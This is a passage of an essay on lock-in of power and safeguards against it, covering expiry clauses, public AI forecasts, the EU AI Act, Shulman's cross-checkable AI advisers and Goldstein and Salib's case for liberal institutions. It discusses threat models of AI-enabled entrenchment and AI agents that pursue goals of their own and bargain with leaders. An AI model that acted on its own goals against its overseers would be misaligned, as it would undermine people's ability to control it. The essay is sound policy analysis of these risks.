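If bad institutions are never renewed, founders who are 60 percent confident that their institution is good should want an expiry clause unless good institutions lapse more than two-thirds of the time. At 99 percent confidence, the clause is a mistake if good institutions lapse just over 1 percent of the time. Madison's objection is therefore strong for well-tested arrangements and weak for new ones. Forethought recommends temporary commitments for questions that people don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use the resources of space.

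The calculation also assumes that the trial can end. If an institution controls the army, giving it power for a year may be as hard to reverse as giving it power permanently.

### Other safeguards

Expiry clauses counter the fifth condition for lock-in through prediction, because a controller has to win support again each time a law is due to expire. Other safeguards address the other conditions.

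Public forecasts weaken the second condition, a controller's lead over its opponents. Citizens already use simulated maps to check the work of partisan mapmakers. In an article on how AI could affect people's understanding of the world, Forethought imagines a world where anyone can get forecasts as good as a superforecaster's on demand. It also warns that access to the best AI will probably be unequal, and that an elite might keep good information for itself while everyone else's gets worse. Even equal access to forecasts doesn't give people equal power to act. Texas Democrats could see what the 2025 map was meant to do, but they didn't have the votes to stop it.

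Limits on personal data make individuals harder to predict and to find. Finding people may matter more to a government, since Chinese police seem to have been much better at tracing protesters than at forecasting protests. But privacy laws do little to prevent forecasts about large groups. Wisconsin's mapmakers could use published precinct results to predict how districts would vote, without knowing how any one person had voted.

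Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some predictive systems. It prohibits social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time on their behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour. It also prohibits AI that uses only a person's profile or an assessment of their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban doesn't generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen.

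These bans remove both a forecast and a lever, the third condition. But the act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted to watch its opponents would probably call them a national security threat, so the bans protect people better from companies and ordinary policing than from a regime determined to stay in power.

A secret ballot also removes a way to control voters. Before 1958, Chilean landlords could see how their workers voted because each party printed its own ballot papers. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) found that after Chile introduced an official secret ballot, right-wing parties lost more support in places where more people had worked under such landlords.

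AI that guessed people's votes would not fully restore the landlords' power over votes. If it guessed from a worker's age, friends and phone records, the guess would be the same however the worker voted, so punishing workers based on it would give them no reason to vote differently. The threat of punishment could still scare them away from anything the AI could observe, such as joining a party.

Rival centres of power can block a controller's actions and make its advantage harder to renew. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did both when it struck down the state's electoral maps. For military AI, Forethought suggests buying systems from several suppliers and giving several branches of government a role in oversight. Such arrangements often lead to deadlock. No more than three of the US Federal Election Commission's six members can belong to the same party, and most important decisions need four votes,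 so the commission can fail to act even when someone has broken the law.

### AI advisers that each side can check

People will ignore an accurate public forecast if they think their opponents have rigged it. To address this, Carl Shulman proposed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that computer scientists on the left and on the right each train an AI to make accurate predictions. Each group would then examine its AI's internal workings to find out what it represents as true, and use this to answer disputed questions. If both systems gave the same answer, each side would have a reason to believe it, because people it trusted had built one of them. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions reaching the same conclusions about dinosaurs.

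Shulman thinks the advice could have an enormous effect if even 5 percent of voters switched parties because of it. The advisers would reduce a ruler's advantage in forecasting, and they could help rivals agree that a proposed institution would be hard to escape.

Agreement between the two systems would be less convincing if they had learned the same mistakes from the same text. Researchers also can't yet read a model's beliefs reliably enough to settle a political argument. And many people may prefer an AI that confirms what they already think. Shulman describes a ruling party that promotes officials according to a loyalty score and uses AI to raise their scores. Its future leaders might then sincerely believe the party's propaganda. He still expects AI to improve public understanding overall.

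Shulman proposes that once AI systems replace soldiers and police, they should refuse illegal orders and resist any illegal attempt to reprogram them. Rival parties should inspect the systems together, and changing their rules should require broad agreement. He also suggests holding elections more often if technological change speeds up. If it became ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain as much change as forty years do now. The same reasoning supports making laws expire sooner.

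### Choosing institutions instead of an end state

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that people who care about the distant future should worry less about which final society would be best and more about which institutions are likely to lead to good societies. They favour markets under democratic government. They use Karl Marx as an example of focusing on the final society instead. He saw real forces pushing wages down but did not foresee that democracies would respond with redistribution and the welfare state.

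Their case is that correcting mistakes takes much less foresight than avoiding them. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the government without knowing which policy is best. The ability to correct mistakes becomes more valuable as the future gets harder to predict.

Goldstein and Salib compare two hypothetical strategies. In the first, a small group with good values tries to seize power. It has a 20 percent chance of success, which would achieve half of the best possible value. The second strategy keeps markets and democracy and is certain to achieve 45 percent. The first has an expected value of only 10 percent (0.2 × 50), though its supporters could say that it aims higher. The example shows why an ambitious goal can be a poor reason to give up democracy, but the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows.

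Goldstein and Salib also argue that lock-in is mainly a question about institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and they point out that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist to prevent one. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups in a democracy would agree to create it.

This is a fair challenge to the claim that lock-in is likely, but it is less reassuring about what would happen if somebody tried it. Democratic safeguards rely partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and loyal AI systems wouldn't refuse. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have goals of their own and bargain with leaders, as people do. But the agents won't bargain if engineers succeed in making them loyal. Shulman's proposal deals with this problem more directly, because it would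 build the ability to refuse orders into the machines.

Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of MacAskill's proposal for a long period of reflection. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would be about 370 times larger after 200 years. To prevent drastic change while people reflected, somebody would have to stop that growth, perhaps by banning the settlement of space. Delaying one irreversible decision or giving one treaty an expiry date requires much less control over other people.

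### Protections that should be hard to undo

Some arrangements should not have to win a new vote every 19 years. Most people are far more than 60 percent confident that governments should not torture their critics, and even a small chance of losing that protection by accident is too high. It is especially important to exempt the rights that keep other arrangements open to change, such as voting and free speech, because a party that benefited from their lapse might never restore them.

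AI could make new protections of this kind necessary. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI system had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of voters with the same opinions. They suggest limiting AI votes or the copying of AI voters, and think many of these rules should be in the constitution so that an ordinary majority can't remove them.

Canada combines lasting rights with temporary exceptions. A legislature can override certain rights in the Canadian Charter, though not the right to vote, for up to five years. The right then returns unless the legislature renews the override, as Quebec did in 2024 to keep its ban on religious symbols for some public employees. If legislators forget to renew the override or can't agree to, the right is restored, which answers much of Madison's worry.

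Germany goes further, and forbids any amendment that would abolish the basic principles of human dignity and democracy. People who write such permanent rules may be wrong about what deserves protection. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and forbade any amendment that would have allowed a ban sooner. Because this protection had an end date, Congress could outlaw the trade from 1 January 1808. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.
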